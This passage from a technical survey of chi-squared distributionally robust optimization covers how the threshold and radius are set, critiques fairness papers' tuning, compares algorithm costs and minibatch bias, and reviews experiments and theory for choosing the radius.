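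Changing the threshold also changes the size of the gradient. For model A, the average factor multiplying ∇ℓ is 0.56 at η = 0.1 and about 21 at η = −10. A learning rate that works at one threshold may therefore be far too high or too low at another, so a fair comparison requires tuning the two together.

When η = 0 and losses are never negative, the method minimises the average squared loss and weights each example in proportion to its loss. Raising the threshold excludes examples whose losses fall below it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* that when η is close to the mean loss, the ReLU-squared loss is approximately the upper semi-variance, the part of the variance that comes from losses above the mean.

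At the other extreme, η exceeds every loss and the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen at the end of training, when every example's loss has fallen below the threshold and the model stops improving. It can also happen at the start. A two-class logistic regression with all weights at zero gives each label probability one half, so its loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every example. With a threshold of 0.7 or more, this model would never start learning.

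A model that predicts one half for everything is then a perfect solution, because its ReLU-squared loss is zero. For squared error with targets of 0 and 1, this already happens at η = 0.25. At any threshold above the loss of the best constant prediction, a useful model cannot have a lower ReLU-squared loss than a model that makes that prediction for every input. The full dual value may still differ between the two, since it also includes η.

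### A fixed threshold means a moving radius

For a given list of losses, each η is the optimal threshold for one particular radius. Rearranging the condition for the optimal η gives

1 + 2ρ = E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²] / (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊])²

For model A at η = 0.1, the mean squared excess is 0.37 and the mean excess is 0.28, so 2ρ is 0.37/0.28² − 1, or about 3.7. The losses change during training while η stays fixed, so the implied radius changes too. For example, if all of model A's losses halve, the easy examples fall to the threshold, only the hard tenth remains above it, and 2ρ rises to 9.

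| Losses at η = 0.1 | Loss on the 90% | Loss on the 10% | Weight L on the 90% | Weight L on the 10% | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained classifier | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 1.86 |
| Model A with all losses halved | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| A model with more equal losses | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 0.24 |

The implied radius ρ grows as the model improves overall, because more losses approach or fall below η, but it shrinks as the losses become more equal. A typical run might start close to ERM, when the untrained model does equally badly on everything, and concentrate on the harder examples as it learns the easy ones. When only 1% of the losses are above η, ρ is at least 49.5. It is undefined once every loss is below η.

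With a fixed penalty weight λ, halving all the losses has the opposite effect, so the two methods would assign increasingly different weights as a model improves, even if their weights were identical at first.

Despite the drift, a model trained at a fixed η is the exact DRO solution for its final implied radius if training converges and the loss is convex in θ. At convergence, the derivative of F with respect to θ is zero, and the derivative with respect to η is zero at the implied radius. This radius is not known in advance, but computing it takes only the two averages in the formula above. Readers of a paper that reports η without the radius cannot tell how large a shift the model was trained for, because η is in the units of the loss and its effect depends on the whole distribution of losses.

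### How later papers set the threshold

Hashimoto and colleagues give one numerical value for η, 0.95, in a simulation that repeatedly retrains a logistic regression. This is the optimal threshold for α_min = 0.2, and they report qualitatively similar results for other values of α_min below 0.5. With natural logarithms, an example's loss exceeds 0.95 only if the model gives its correct label a probability below 39%, so training ignores every correctly classified example and some misclassified ones. The threshold also exceeds 0.69, the loss of a constant classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The simulation rules out this classifier by fixing the norm of the weight vector at 1, but without such a constraint, training with the same η could produce it. Because the data change from round to round, the radius implied by η = 0.95 may not match α_min = 0.2 throughout.

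Peet-Pare and colleagues follow the recipe most closely. They study performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives, for instance because loan applicants adjust their details to suit a credit model. They fix ρ in advance, train linear models at different thresholds and use binary search to find the best threshold. The search is justified because their cross-entropy loss is convex for such models. Their choice of ρ was less principled. On a credit dataset with 18,358 entries, they chose it so that overall accuracy would differ from that of ERM "significantly, but not drastically". They also note that the best η depends on the data as well as on ρ, so a threshold found before deployment may no longer be best once the data change.

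Their simulation with an 80% majority and a 20% minority shows that the robust model can lower overall accuracy. In the setting with the smallest response to deployment, ERM reached 89% accuracy on the majority and 54% on the minority after 30 rounds of retraining. The robust model reached 69% and 67%. It almost closed the gap, but its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 83% for ERM.

The choice of η matters most visibly in the comparison by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They propose a different way to train without group labels, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), in which a second model assigns the weights. That model sees only an example's features and label, so it can raise the weight of a recognisable region of the data but cannot easily single out scattered errors. For the DRO baseline, they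 ran the code that Hashimoto and colleagues had published, and treated η as a separate "fairness" parameter. One version of the baseline uses the tuning procedure from the original paper, and the other uses the η with the best overall AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

The table gives overall AUC, followed by AUC for the worst of the groups defined by race and sex, averaged over ten runs. The tasks are to predict income (Adult), passing the bar exam (LSAC) and rearrest within two years (COMPAS).

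| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.748 / 0.674 |
| DRO, η tuned as in the original paper | 0.874 / 0.843 | 0.662 / 0.638 | 0.619 / 0.572 |
| DRO, η tuned for overall AUC | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.699 / 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.907 / 0.881 | 0.823 / 0.798 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

Selecting η for overall performance also helped the worst group on every dataset, by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The procedure meant to protect that group did worse than ERM on all three datasets. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that DRO concentrated on mislabelled examples in COMPAS, where the recorded outcomes are known to be noisy.

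Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A sufficiently negative η makes DRO nearly identical to ERM, so tuning DRO for the best overall AUC should give a result close to ERM's if the search includes low enough thresholds and the learning rate suits each one. On LSAC, DRO's AUC was more than ten points below ERM's. Either the range of thresholds was too narrow or the optimisation went wrong. The selected values of η would help to show which, but Lahoti and colleagues do not list them. The comparison is good evidence that DRO is difficult to tune, but weaker evidence that ARL is better than well-tuned DRO. Lahoti and colleagues released code for ARL and all of their baselines, so others can test a wider range of thresholds.

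Wang and colleagues later gave DRO the true share of the smallest group, and it still did badly. They turned two classification datasets into regression problems by predicting the 0 or 1 label under squared error. On both, DRO converged to a model that predicts roughly 0.5 for everyone.

| | Overall error, ERM | Overall error, DRO | Worst-group error, ERM | Worst-group error, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
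| Law School | 0.129 | 0.249 | 0.198 | 0.250 |
| COMPAS | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.251 |

DRO nearly eliminated the differences between groups, but only by making every group worse off, including the worst one. The dual explains how this can happen even when the solver works correctly. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every example, so its robust risk is 0.25 at any radius. As the radius grows, the robust risk of an informative model approaches its highest loss on any example, which exceeds 0.25 if even one prediction is on the wrong side of 0.5. The constant model therefore solves the robust problem when the ball is large enough. The bound on group loss remains valid, but minimising a loose upper bound can raise the quantity it bounds.

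Wang and colleagues also report classification results. Their DRO entries for COMPAS, including an "accuracy" of 24.97%, repeat the average errors from the regression table, presumably because of a copying mistake. On Law School, DRO had a classification accuracy of 60%, compared with 86% for ERM.

An inflated radius may have contributed. Wang and colleagues state the dual with the multiplier √(1 + 2(1/α_min − 1)²), which they took from Hashimoto and colleagues, who mixed conventions and so doubled the intended radius. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the same multiplier with a divergence defined without the ½. Selecting η by comparing dual values with this multiplier will tend to give a higher threshold than is correct for α_min.

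In the survival-analysis paper, which trains models to predict the time until an event such as death, the user sets α_min instead of tuning η, and the algorithm finds the optimal η by binary search before every gradient step. The paper credits Hashimoto and colleagues for alternating these two steps, but their binary search retrains the model at every threshold. Searching with θ fixed requires only the current losses, and it works even for neural networks because F is then always convex in η. Updating η this way also keeps the radius constant as the losses change.

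## Algorithms that solve for the threshold, and what they cost

The survival-analysis method solves for η before every gradient step. Each solve takes only a few dozen passes over a list of losses, but computing that list requires evaluating the model on the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent for ERM needs only a few examples per step.

Levy and colleagues count the single-example gradients an algorithm computes before the robust risk is within ε of its minimum. Below, N is the number of training examples and n is the minibatch size. For convex losses with bounded slope, full-batch training takes on the order of 1/ε² steps and therefore N/ε² gradients. Stochastic gradient descent on the average loss needs about 1/ε² gradients, regardless of the size of the dataset. Most alternatives to full-batch training try to remove the factor of N.

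### Joint gradient steps on the model and the threshold

With a fixed penalty weight λ, the dual is a plain average over examples:

E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²/(2λ) + η + λ/2]

Stochastic gradient descent can therefore update θ and η together. For each example it draws, the algorithm computes the current weight w = (ℓ − η)₊/λ and takes two steps, with learning rates γ_θ and γ_η:

θ ← θ − γ_θ · w ∇ℓ(θ)

η ← η + γ_η · (w − 1)

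The algorithm raises the threshold η when the weights average more than 1, which lowers the weights, and reduces η when they average less than 1. The threshold settles where the average weight is 1, which is the condition for the optimal η. When all losses lie between 0 and B, the algorithm can keep η between −λ and B, so no weight exceeds 1 + B/λ. Levy and colleagues derive that this method needs about 1/(λ²ε²) gradients.

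A fixed radius turns λ into a third variable and adds λρ to the objective. The result is still an average over examples, but its gradients can be arbitrarily large. A single example contributes the following to the derivative with respect to λ:

(1 + 2ρ)/2 − (ℓ − η)₊²/(2λ²)

For model A at ρ = 0.5, the optimum is at η = −0.16 and λ = 0.54. At that point, each easy example contributes 0.78 to the gradient in λ and each hard one contributes −7. These contributions cancel because easy examples are nine times as common. If λ falls to a tenth of its optimal value, a hard example contributes −799, and its weight in the update to θ rises from 4 to 40.

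Small values of λ are hard to avoid, because the optimal λ equals the mean excess loss, E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]. This is zero when all losses are equal, as they are for model B, or when the ball is so large that the robust risk equals the highest loss. The instability therefore tends to get worse as training evens out the losses. Namkoong and Duchi found that stochastic gradient descent failed on this problem even when they kept λ above a lower bound that shrank over time, but they left out the simulations. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning*, also report that λ is likely to approach zero in practice. Eliminating λ algebraically avoids the division but brings back the square root, whose minibatch gradients are biased.

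### A stored weight for every example

Namkoong and Duchi instead return to the original problem and store a probability p_i for each of the N examples. Their primal–dual method treats training as a game between the model and the weights. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw example i with probability p_i.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ using that example. It needs no extra weight, because examples with high p_i come up more often.
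3. Increase p_i in proportion to ℓ_i/p_i. Dividing by p_i compensates for the unequal chances of drawing each example.
4. Move the weights to the nearest point in the ball.

The last step changes every weight, which would normally take time proportional to N. Namkoong and Duchi reduce this to about log N by keeping the weights in a balanced search tree that also stores the sums of each branch. They also set a minimum for each p_i, because dividing by a tiny probability would produce huge updates.

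The method needs about (1 + ρN)/ε² gradients. Namkoong and Duchi shrink their radius in proportion to 1/N, so ρN stays constant and the number of gradients is close to what ERM needs. With a fixed radius, the number grows linearly with N. At ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 million examples, it is about 600,000/ε², half as many as full-batch training needs.

Their largest experiment classified news articles from the Reuters corpus, with 723,969 training examples and a radius of 50/N, or about 0.00007. The primal–dual method quickly came within about 2% of the optimum, but full-batch gradient descent eventually reached a lower objective value.

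*Drago* (2024) adds variance reduction to the primal–dual approach, reusing earlier gradient information to reduce noise. It handles both KL and chi-squared sets, with the chi-squared divergence defined without the factor of ½. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, give Drago's computation as proportional to N√N · log(1/ε). Reducing the error ε therefore takes little extra computation, but the computation grows faster with the dataset size N than it does in full-batch training.

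### Solving for η on each minibatch

A simpler approach treats each minibatch as if it were the whole dataset. The algorithm draws n examples, computes their losses, finds the optimal η for those losses, and takes a gradient step with the resulting weights.

For the penalised problem, sorting gives η exactly. Suppose only the i highest losses in the batch have positive weight. The weights must average 1 over the batch, so

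η = (mean of the i highest losses) − λn/i

The correct i is the one for which this η lies between the i-th and (i + 1)-th highest losses. For a fixed radius, the algorithm can find the batch's η by bisection. Both methods take little computation compared with computing n gradients of a model with many parameters.

Solving for η and λ separately on each batch gives an estimate of the robust risk that is too low on average. This is because the true robust risk uses one choice of η and λ for all the data, whereas each batch uses the choice that minimizes its own dual value, and an average of minima is never higher than the minimum of the average.

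The table shows how large this bias can be for model A, which has a loss of 0.2 on 90% of the data and 2.0 on the rest. The values are averages over random batches.

| Batch size | Robust risk at ρ = 0.5 | Weight on the hard 10% | Penalised risk at λ = 0.54 | Weight on the hard 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.38 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 33% | 0.62 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 39% | 0.64 | 39% |
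| All the data | 0.92 | 40% | 0.65 | 40% |

With a batch of one, there is nothing to reweight, so the method is identical to ERM. Small batches therefore pull training towards ERM, more strongly with a fixed radius than with a fixed penalty.

The difference follows from the closed forms of the two risks. When no weight is zero, the penalised risk of a batch is its mean loss plus its variance divided by 2λ. The variance within a random batch of size n is on average 1 − 1/n times the variance in the full data, so the bias is exactly Var(ℓ)/(2λn). The robust risk instead contains the standard deviation, which a rare group makes much less reliable. If a group makes up one nth of the data, more than a third of batches contain none of its members, and the spread it causes is absent from those batches.

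For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times

- B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) for a fixed radius
- B²/(λn) for a fixed penalty

Quadrupling the batch roughly halves the first bound and quarters the second. Neither bound can be improved by more than constant or logarithmic factors when the losses take only two values. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias for a fixed radius also falls as 1/n, regardless of ρ.

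These bounds determine the batch size n. With a fixed radius, reducing the bias to ε requires n of about (1 + ρ)/ε². The algorithm also needs about 1/ε² steps, so it computes about (1 + ρ)/ε⁴ gradients in total. With a fixed penalty, n needs to be only about 1/(λε), and the noise in the penalised gradient falls as 1/n, which allows larger steps. Unless λ is very small, an accelerated method for smooth losses can therefore reduce the number of steps to about 1/ε, for a total of about 1/(λε²) gradients. The noise is not guaranteed to fall this way with a fixed radius, because for every batch size Levy and colleagues construct a problem whose gradient variance is still of order ρ.

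Ghosh and colleagues remove the bias by increasing the batch size geometrically until it covers the whole dataset. Steps take more computation as the batch grows, but they also become more accurate, and they are exact once the batch is the full dataset. For strongly convex losses, they show that accuracy then improves in proportion to the computation used. The method requires sampling without replacement, so that a batch of size N is the full dataset. They give another reason, that n draws with replacement yield only about log n distinct examples, but this is wrong. For example, 1,000 draws with replacement from a million examples almost always yield more than 990 distinct ones.

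### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the same expected gradient as a very large batch while usually drawing a small one. To match a batch of 10,240, for example, the algorithm computes the robust gradient of a batch of 10 and adds a random correction. It picks a level J from 1 to 10, with probability 1/2 for J = 1, 1/4 for J = 2 and so on, and draws 10 · 2^J examples. To get the correction, it takes the robust gradient of all these examples, subtracts the average of the robust gradients of the two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of picking J.

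Each correction estimates the average change in the gradient when the batch size doubles. Dividing it by the probability of J offsets how rarely that level is drawn, so in expectation the corrections add up to the change from a batch of 10 to a batch of 10,240. The method draws only 110 examples on average.

The method adds noise, because the rare high levels have large multipliers. For the penalised problem, Levy and colleagues show that this noise grows only logarithmically with the target batch size. The method then needs about 1/(λε²) gradients, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. With a fixed radius, the noise has no such bound, so the method has no guarantee.

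### A doubling search over λ

To solve the problem with a fixed radius, Levy and colleagues minimise the penalised risk plus λρ over both θ and λ. They first restrict λ to the range from ε/(2ρ) to B/ρ, which raises the minimum by at most ε/2 and keeps λ away from zero. Minimising jointly over this range would take about 1/ε⁵ gradients, because the learning rates must be small enough for the smallest λ, even though λ may have to move far. They therefore divide the range into intervals whose upper ends are twice their lower ends, train a separate model on each, and keep the one with the lowest estimated objective. With B = 1, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, λ runs from 0.01 to 2, and eight intervals cover it.

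Training on an interval takes about 1/(λε²) gradients. The lowest interval dominates the total, and since λ is about ε/ρ there, the whole search takes about ρ/ε³ gradients. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) also reduces the constrained problem to a penalised one.

The table collects the counts for convex losses, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

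| Method | Fixed radius ρ | Fixed penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Joint steps on θ and η | No guarantee | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Stored example weights | (1 + ρN)/ε² | Not analysed |
| η solved on each minibatch | (1 + ρ)/ε⁴ | 1/(λε²) if the loss is smooth, otherwise 1/(λε³) |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | ρ/ε³, with the doubling search | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound for any method | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

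At ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the doubling search takes less computation than full-batch training once the dataset has more than about 100 examples, and minibatches take less than full-batch training above about 20,000. These break-even points are rough because they ignore constants. The lower bound of ρ/ε², from Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper, is smaller than the doubling search's complexity by a factor of 1/ε, and Levy and colleagues left open which of the two is closer to the optimum.

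### Results on digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested these methods on two image-classification problems. The first mixes 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 600 typed digits, so typed digits make up 1% of the training data. The second is ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In both, they trained only a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained with ERM, which keeps the problem convex. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and batch size.

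The table gives the number of epochs, or passes' worth of gradients, needed to come within 2% of the best training objective.

| Batch size | Digits, ρ = 1 | Digits, λ = 0.05 | ImageNet, ρ = 1 | ImageNet, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not reached | 107 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 74 | 104 | 5 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 131 | 5 | 5 |
| Full batch | 570 | 1,680 | 160 | 180 |

With CVaR included, full-batch training needed 9 to 16 times as many gradients as the best minibatch size on digits, and 27 to 36 times as many on ImageNet. The time saved also depended on batch size. For the penalised objective on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes for full-batch training. Batches of 10 needed only seven epochs but took 850 minutes, because many small steps use the hardware inefficiently.

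Batches larger than about 10 showed little bias in most cases. The main exception was the fixed radius on digits, where batches of 50 never came within 2% of the optimum. This is probably because typed digits are so rare that about 60% of batches of 50 contain none, compared with fewer than 1% of batches of 500. When a minority is small, the batch has to be large enough to include several of its members in most steps.

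Levy and colleagues also investigated why small batches worked so well elsewhere. At the end of training, they compared the robust risk on the full data with the average robust risk of small batches. The gap was large, as the theory predicts, yet the trained models were close to optimal. They suggest this bias may be nearly the same for all θ, in which case it changes the value of the objective but hardly changes which θ minimizes it. If so, minibatches are adequate for training, but anyone reporting the robust risk or comparing models by it should compute it on a much larger sample.

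Multilevel Monte Carlo has a theoretical advantage because it removes the bias, but the bias mattered little here, and the method's noise made it slower than ordinary minibatches. On the penalised objective, it failed to come within 2% of the optimum in the allotted 300 epochs on digits or 30 on ImageNet.

In Levy and colleagues' experiments on digits, updating θ and η jointly matched the minibatch method when the penalty was strong. The joint method fell further behind as λ decreased from 0.05 to 0.0005, consistent with its computation scaling as 1/λ². It was not much harder to tune, because the learning rate for η had little effect on the result.

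With a fixed radius of 1, the primal–dual method was clearly faster than minibatches on digits, despite the factor N in its guarantee, but much slower on ImageNet. Levy and colleagues explain that the factor N is a bound on the sum of squared losses, to which confidently classified examples add almost nothing. Fewer than 100 training digits remained misclassified, compared with more than 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The method was also harder to tune. When the learning rate for the weights was too high, it usually settled on a poor solution instead of visibly diverging. The best rate on ImageNet was 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

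DRO improved the worst subgroup's loss more than its accuracy. On digits, where a subgroup is one digit in either typed or handwritten form, DRO reduced the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% relative to ERM but raised its accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy did not visibly change, and average loss was slightly worse. On ImageNet, loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy on them rose by about four percentage points. Average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about one point.

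Levy and colleagues used validation data with subgroup labels to choose ρ, λ and α. Training needed no subgroup labels, but the reported gains depend on having some for tuning.

### Neural networks and other non-convex losses

The results on minibatch bias and noise do not require convexity, so solving for η on each batch also makes sense for a neural network. The guarantee of reaching the global minimum depends on convexity. Without it, the usual theoretical goal is an ε-stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε.

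*Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves such a result for joint steps on θ and η with a fixed penalty. The difficulty is that the dual squares the excess loss. If a loss grows like x², the objective grows like x⁴, so its curvature and the noise in its gradient increase without limit as x grows. No single learning rate is then safe everywhere, even though the original loss is well behaved.

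Jin and colleagues show that the curvature and the noise can be large only where the gradient is large. Their algorithm therefore moves θ and η by the same distance at every step, in the direction of −m, where m is a running average of recent minibatch gradients, known as momentum. It reaches an ε-stationary point after about 1/ε⁴ gradients, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. This count is not comparable with those for convex losses, where ε is the distance from the best objective value. The bound also grows as 1/λ³ when λ is small, so training with a weak penalty may still take many gradients.

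The experiments used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with λ = 0.1 and batches of 128. (The paper's formula for the conjugate assumes a divergence without the ½, so if the code follows it, this is λ = 0.2 in the convention used here.) On a dataset of more than 160,000 faces labelled by age, ordinary stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100 epochs, while the method with fixed-length steps converged after about 25.

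The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with between 1,425 and 4,985 training images per class. The fixed-length steps gave higher test accuracy than ordinary momentum on every class when both were used on the same robust objective, and raised accuracy on the worst class from 44.8% to 49.8%. The test compares only optimisers, since it includes no model trained with ERM, but it suggests that some poor results for DRO may come from failing to minimise the objective rather than from the objective itself.

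A stationary point may still be a bad model. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a much simpler model, a single neuron with squared loss. Its method assigns weights to K known groups instead of individual examples, with an optional chi-squared or KL penalty on unequal weights. Even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong, the squared distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most a constant times the best neuron's loss on its worst group, plus ε. The constant must exceed 1 because matching the best neuron exactly is computationally intractable, even with one group.

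Cao and colleagues build on a 2024 method for chi-squared DRO over individual examples. That method required a large penalty and bounds on the fourth moment of the loss, and it had to store two earlier copies of the model's parameters. The new version instead stores past information about the K group weights, which takes far less memory and makes the method easier to combine with standard optimisers. The proof covers one neuron under restrictions on the input distribution, so it provides little evidence about deep networks.

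Feoktistov and colleagues designed their optimiser, ALSO, around how people train deep networks in practice. Most use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, whereas most DRO methods take plain gradient steps. Variance reduction also tends to work poorly with data augmentation and batch normalisation, and some versions store a gradient for every training example. ALSO takes an Adam step on θ and a separate gradual step on the weights, which may belong to examples or to groups. They prove convergence for non-convex losses and report better results than existing DRO methods on several tasks, including imbalanced and tabular data. ALSO penalises KL divergence, so these results are only indirect evidence about chi-squared training.

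One of their objections applies to any method that solves for the worst-case weights exactly. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the model has not yet learned an example, but an exact method immediately gives that example more weight. In the chi-squared case, this is mainly a problem when the radius is fixed. Suppose the losses of an untrained network have a standard deviation of only 0.01 and no weight is zero. At ρ = 0.5, an example one standard deviation above the mean still gets a weight of 2, compared with about 1.02 under a fixed penalty of λ = 0.54.

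Levy and colleagues released a PyTorch layer that solves for η on each minibatch. The user chooses a chi-squared radius, a chi-squared penalty or CVaR, then passes the batch's losses through the layer before computing gradients. This adds three lines to an ordinary training loop and works with any model and PyTorch's optimisers. Feoktistov and colleagues have published the code for ALSO.

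## Theory of the radius: confidence sets, minority size and sample size

All of these algorithms need a radius ρ, and the theory for choosing it depends on the ball's purpose. The radius should shrink in proportion to 1/n if the ball guards against sampling error, and stay fixed if it guards against a real shift, such as a hidden minority.

### A radius for sampling error

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, derive the shrinking radius. With the ½ in the divergence, their rule for n examples is

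ρ = q/(2n)

Here q is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For an upper bound that holds with 95% probability, q is the 90% quantile, 2.71. For a two-sided 95% interval, q is the 95% quantile, 3.84.

Substituting this radius into the closed form for small ρ gives

robust risk = m + √q · σ/√n

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses. Since √2.71 is 1.645, the robust risk is the mean loss plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit. Duchi and colleagues prove that the lowest robust risk over all θ is an upper bound on the lowest expected loss that any θ can achieve in the population. The probability that this bound holds tends to exactly 95% as n grows, provided that the best θ is unique. The result also covers some dependent data, such as the output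 of a Markov chain that quickly forgets its starting point.

These balls are very small. With 1,000 examples, ρ is 0.00135. Model A, which has loss 0.2 on 90% of the examples and 2.0 on the rest, then has a robust risk of 0.408, compared with an average loss of 0.380. The worst-case weights raise the share of the high-loss examples only from 10% to 11.6%. DRO selects model B, which has loss 0.5 on every example, only if there are 54 examples or fewer. With more data, the ball is small enough that A has the lower robust risk, so DRO selects A. This is the right choice for minimizing average loss, but it does nothing to reduce the loss on the hardest 10% of examples.

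An older rule makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. If the data can take 20 distinct values, this requires the 95% quantile with 19 degrees of freedom, which is 30.1 instead of 3.84. The radius is then 7.8 times as large, and the margin added to the mean loss is 2.8 times as large.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) tested both rules on a shop that orders 30 units without knowing demand. Each of 1,000 simulations drew 30 observations of demand and computed a 95% interval for the expected loss. The older rule's intervals contained the true value 99.6% of the time when demand had five possible values, and essentially always when it had ten or more. The intervals using one degree of freedom contained it 94% to 96% of the time, as did the textbook intervals based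 on the normal distribution. Lam used balls based on reversed KL divergence, but the same large-sample theory applies to chi-squared.

One degree of freedom is enough because only one number, the expected loss, is being estimated. The smaller ball often excludes the true distribution. If demand is continuous, it always does, because every distribution in the ball puts all its weight on observed values. The bound can still hold, because it only requires some distribution in the ball to have an expected loss at least as high as the true one.

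The older rule has the advantage that, if the ball contains the true distribution, the robust risk is a valid bound for every θ at once, whereas the one-degree rule covers a single θ chosen in advance. Lam shows how to enlarge the smaller ball so that its bounds hold for every θ at once too. The required quantile depends on how strongly the losses of different models are correlated, and it exists only if the class of models is simple enough. Neither rule is much use for a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly. The mean and standard deviation of its training losses are both close to zero, so the supposed upper bound is too, however badly the network does on new data.

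Kuhn and colleagues note that empirical likelihood, the statistical theory behind the one-degree rule, typically gives asymmetric intervals, unlike the normal approximation. With a chi-squared ball, the interval is symmetric until the worst-case or best-case weight of some example reaches zero. After that, the non-negativity constraint on the weights keeps both ends within the range of the observed losses.

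### Calibrating a small ball without a confidence level

Even a correct 95% bound may not lead to a good model. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, call fixed confidence levels "open loop", because the user picks 90%, 95% or 99% without looking at the data or the objective. They see no reason why these levels should give good results on new data. In their portfolio example, these levels gave very conservative solutions.

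They also object to choosing the radius by average performance on new data alone. They consider small amounts of robustness, set through a penalty of strength 1/λ. The ERM solution minimizes the average loss, so the slope of the average loss is zero there. Moving the parameters a small distance from that solution therefore raises the average loss in proportion to the square of the distance, while the variance of the loss falls in proportion to the distance itself. A small amount of robustness thus reduces the variance much more than it raises the average loss.

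Two examples fit this pattern. The first is a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, with a KL penalty. A strength of 0.2 improved the estimated log-likelihood on new data by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. Doubling the strength gave about the same log-likelihood as ERM, with almost 40% less variance. The second is a portfolio of ten assets chosen using only 50 monthly returns. Every amount of robustness lowered expected utility, so tuning for the mean would have selected none. Yet a strength of 3 reduced the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%.

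Gotoh and colleagues recommend estimating both quantities with the bootstrap, which retrains the model on random resamples of the data, and then choosing a point on the resulting curve of mean against variance. The theory covers only small balls. In their experiments, as robustness increased, the variance fell more slowly and the mean worsened faster.

In a later paper, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the same group, Gotoh, Kim and Lim, interpret the trade-off in terms of a model's fragility. For a small chi-squared ball, the robust risk exceeds the mean loss by √ρ times √(2 · Var(ℓ)), and they treat the second factor as a measure of how fragile the model is. The radius then determines how much weight spread gets relative to mean loss.

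Other sets of distributions give different measures of fragility. If every weight has a cap slightly above 1, as in CVaR at a level close to 1, the worst distribution takes weight from the easiest examples and spreads it evenly over the others, so the measure is the mean loss minus the lowest loss. For model A this is only 0.18, while the standard deviation is 0.54. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a solution that is robust by one of these measures can be more fragile than ERM by another.

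### From minority share to radius

A fixed radius can follow directly from the size of the smallest group to be protected. Suppose a group makes up a share α of the data. Moving all the weight to this group multiplies each member's weight by at most 1/α. Since L ≤ 1/α and L has mean 1,

E_P[L²] ≤ (1/α) · E_P[L] = 1/α

The ball requires E_P[L²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ, so it contains the group's distribution if

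2ρ = 1/α − 1

The multiplier √(1 + 2ρ) in the dual is then 1/√α. For a group with a share α of 10%, the radius ρ is 4.5 and the multiplier is 3.16.

No smaller radius works for every group of this size. In a training set where each example either belongs to the group or does not, L is 1/α on the group and zero elsewhere, so E_P[L²] equals 1/α. A smaller radius is enough only if the group overlaps with the rest of the population, for instance if people inside and outside it often have identical features and labels.

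The radius also covers every larger group and, as *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out, every combination of groups whose shares add up to at least α. Two groups of 5% each are therefore covered jointly at α = 0.1, but not separately. If losses are never negative, each group's average loss is still at most twice the robust risk, because adding other examples to a 5% group until it makes up 10% of the data can at most halve its average loss.

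The closest published result appears to be in Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper. In a proof about sample size, they calculate the minimum probability an event must have for the ball to contain a distribution concentrated entirely on it. For chi-squared, this minimum is 1/(1 + 2ρ), and setting it equal to α gives the radius above. They do not present this as a rule for choosing ρ, and they describe the exact link between subpopulation size and the ball as "challenging".

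The ball contains other distributions besides groups of share α. At ρ = 4.5 it includes every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, but also distributions that multiply the weights of a few examples by much more than ten. Duchi and Namkoong explain that the robust risk is the largest value of a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so no single group size describes the risk.

### The larger radii in published work

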